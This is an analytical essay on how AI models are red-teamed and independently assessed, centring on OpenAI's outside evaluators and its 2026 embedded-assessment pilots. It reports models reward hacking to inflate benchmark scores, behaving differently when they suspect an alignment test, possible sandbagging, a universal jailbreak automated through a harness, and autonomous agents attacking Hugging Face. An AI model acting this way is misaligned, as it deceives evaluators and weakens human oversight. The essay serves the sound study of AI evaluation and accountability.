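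The broadest criticism came from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They examined six exercises, including OpenAI's for GPT-4, along with 104 research papers and the public comments that the US standards institute had received on the subject. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a company should report afterwards. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which is a concern for a network whose members might work only five hours a year.

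All six exercises uncovered problems, but none stopped the model's release. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", precautions that reassure people more than they protect them. They suggested that red teaming rarely stops a release because internal teams have conflicting interests and outside teams that might recommend stopping it usually lack the power to do so.

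The finding about releases is weaker than it looks because the researchers worked from public reports, and companies mostly publish reports about models they have decided to release. Red teaming can also be useful without stopping a release. DALL-E 2's testers persuaded OpenAI to restrict its first release, and test findings led to GPT-4o's voice classifier. Feffer and colleagues observed that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They disputed the claim that such testing is sufficient, which Ahmad and her co-authors don't make. Ahmad and her co-authors cite the Carnegie Mellon study when they write that red teaming is "not a panacea", and they thank Feffer for advice.

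Feffer and colleagues list questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise. Ahmad and colleagues give good general answers to those about the version of the model, the make-up of the team and the instructions. They say much less about how much risk is acceptable and who is accountable for fixing what testers find. They conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers, but they do not propose who should set the thresholds or what a company should have to do when a model crosses one.

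## From individual testers to outside organisations inside OpenAI

In 2025 Ahmad gave a talk at the SoLaR workshop titled "Third party assessments and assurances for deploying safer AI systems". A third party assessment is an evaluation by an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety claims or adds evidence to them. Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 reported individual problems to OpenAI's staff, who drew the overall conclusions. A third party assessor is supposed to reach its own conclusion, as the Alignment Research Center did when it tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. The team that ran that test later became METR, a separate nonprofit, which assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

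### Three kinds of assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, an unsigned post from November 2025, divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to judge what a model can do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged evaluations of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. It gave the assessors early versions of the model, and those working on biology and cybersecurity tested it both with and without mitigations. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the answers alone may look like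 honest mistakes.

OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. Because a malicious user could train away the safeguards, staff retrained the models themselves to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then checked whether the models reached the level OpenAI classes as "High" under its safety rules. Few outsiders have the equipment or expertise to repeat such an experiment, so the assessors relied on OpenAI to run it and spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results and recommending improvements. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had turned down the others.

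For expert probing, OpenAI invited specialists to test their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. They used a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Having to imagine the novice was a weakness, because people who know a procedure well easily forget what a beginner doesn't know. In 2024, Ahmad and three co-authors had proposed human interaction evaluations, which would have had real novices use the model.

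OpenAI contrasts only expert probing with red teaming. It describes red teaming as detailed stress testing of safeguards that also supplies data for building evaluations. The 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues used the term more broadly, counting scientists' judgements of the o1 models' biology protocols as red teaming. The other two kinds differ more clearly from red teaming. An independent evaluator chooses its own method and makes a claim about the model, whereas a red teamer mostly supplies examples. A methodology reviewer examines the developer's evidence and may never prompt the model.

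### What the assessors sign

Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says it does this to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract clause it released requires written approval before any publication and doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal.

The same contract makes its own terms confidential, along with anything an assessor learns from a model that is not public at the proposed date of publication. The definition includes "versions and snapshots" of models, so it seems to cover results from early versions, which assessors often test, even after the finished model is on sale. Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work on the public version of a model without approval, and ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets.

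OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to go easy on a model, but assessors, like members of the Red Teaming Network, still depend on OpenAI for their next invitation. METR and the security firm Irregular both published their own reports on GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had done the same for o1. Readers can't tell what OpenAI asked these organisations to change.

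### Days instead of months

Outside assessors need enough time to test as well as a contract. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

The reply is reasonable for tests that already exist, since software can run thousands of prompts overnight. It is less convincing for the work OpenAI recruited outsiders to do. Nathan Labenz's complaint about the GPT-4 testers suggests that people need time to learn how to prompt a new model. The review of gpt-oss took weeks even though the assessors ran none of the experiments. In its November post, OpenAI set out confidentiality and pay terms in some detail but did not promise assessors a minimum testing period.

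### Why expert prompting is no longer enough

By 2026 a tester also needed more equipment. OpenAI explained in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) that many earlier evaluations had treated models as chatbots, with someone asking a question and judging the answer. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and recovering from its mistakes. How well it does depends partly on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry a failed action. A model may finish a job in one harness but never in another. A chemist typing questions into a chat window could therefore conclude in good faith that a model is harmless when a determined user with better software would get much more out of it.

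Test results also depend on the budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the amount of text a model could process in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call a score that is still rising a lower bound, and that they report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. For example, if an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, the success rate is 2%, and an attacker who can keep trying would pay about $1,000 on average for a success.

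Evaluations can also overestimate what a model can do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it expects the model to succeed a given share of the time. METR measures task length by how long a person would need. Its first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR counted only the successes without reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

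Six hours is the better estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do properly, though it may be a little low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if there had been no shortcut. The correction depends on reviewers looking at how the model reached its answers, so anyone who read only the scores would have believed the larger number.

Apollo Research had a different problem when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. It gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), against 0% in the comparison samples. The good behaviour may be real, but how a model behaves when it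 suspects a test is poor evidence of how it would behave otherwise. An assessor who could not see the reasoning would have had no reason to doubt the result.

OpenAI responded to these difficulties by advising evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and giving them access to reasoning traces where needed. It also asked them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, because people are likely to use the models there. These steps should lead to fewer underestimates of what the models can do, but they also make evaluators rely on OpenAI for part of their method.

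Safeguard testing has changed in the same way. Experts at the AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern into each request and preserved it through long exchanges. People found the attack and software repeated it, which is close to the division of labour that Ahmad and her colleagues had hoped for. In their white paper, they had expected automation to take over part of red teaming, and by July 2026 OpenAI had its own automated attacker, GPT-Red.

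In its May guidance, OpenAI covered what models can do and how well safeguards hold, but did not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Evidence of misalignment may be in training records or in how a company's own staff use a model, and outside testers had rarely seen either.

### Altman's promise and the October dismissals

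In an embedded assessment, an outside organisation's staff work inside the developer, with agreed access to internal systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues for these assessments. One of its eight authors, Markus Anderljung, had written with Ahmad about human interaction evaluations. The paper argues that the risks of advanced models depend on how developers use and govern them internally, but that most outside evaluations have tested models through external interfaces before release. It calls for developers to begin at once with three subjects: how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

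Company leaders had already promised something similar after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the details alarmed the field. Anthropic said it would bring evaluators inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

Six days later, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations called for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they assess, and be open about their access and terms. They also wanted each company to host several organisations and let them disagree in public.

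OpenAI soon published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The terms include time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies ask the same of security researchers. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a company trains or supervises its models, because outsiders could not exploit that finding.

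On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

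Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether Korbak broke a rule. The case mattered to assessors because of his role. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes him as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Embedded assessors depend on employees like him, who have to decide what they may say. The three researchers later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to host evaluators.

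### The four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other two are Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and METR.

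| Organisation | What it will assess | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would be able to tell | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which its researchers will analyse with Goodfire's own platform |
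| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its work and records from the systems that monitor it |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

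An outside expert with only a finished model could not answer these questions. Apollo, for example, will check whether training rewarded models for subverting control and whether the models have tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining, and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well.

The publication terms improve on the 2025 contract in one important respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of its agreement, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights, and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce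 can take disputes with OpenAI to company executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI still keeps a good deal of control. It has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for more access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

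### How far this is from employee-like access

Ahmad, whom NPR identifies as OpenAI's "frontier assurances lead", defended the programme on X. She wrote that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive models and tools OpenAI's own researchers use, and that these mattered most for assessing current safety claims.

Critics objected mainly to how narrow the access was. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx wanted interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted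 to abandon quietly.

Ahmad and the critics can both be right, because assessors can have deep access to a chosen subject and still be unable to look anywhere else. But Altman's phrase implied that they would be free to look around, and the pilots don't allow that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and approved of the choice of assessors, but he also concluded that the pilots fall short of the pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention what Altman had promised.

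OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. A cautious start is defensible when outsiders are handling unreleased models, but an employee who wants to raise a concern may hesitate if the company will learn of the conversation beforehand, especially so soon after the dismissals.

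The pilots also last only six weeks. GovAI recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the pilots are closer to a single inspection.

Their independence varies. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing such an offer suggests some independence, but Goodfire's work is meant mainly to help OpenAI debug its training, which makes it as much a service as an assessment.

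The limits on publication may matter more than any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Transluce faces a stricter rule at OpenAI for one kind of evidence, since it may not publish any results about models the company uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive all of Transluce's findings, but the public will see only those about released models.
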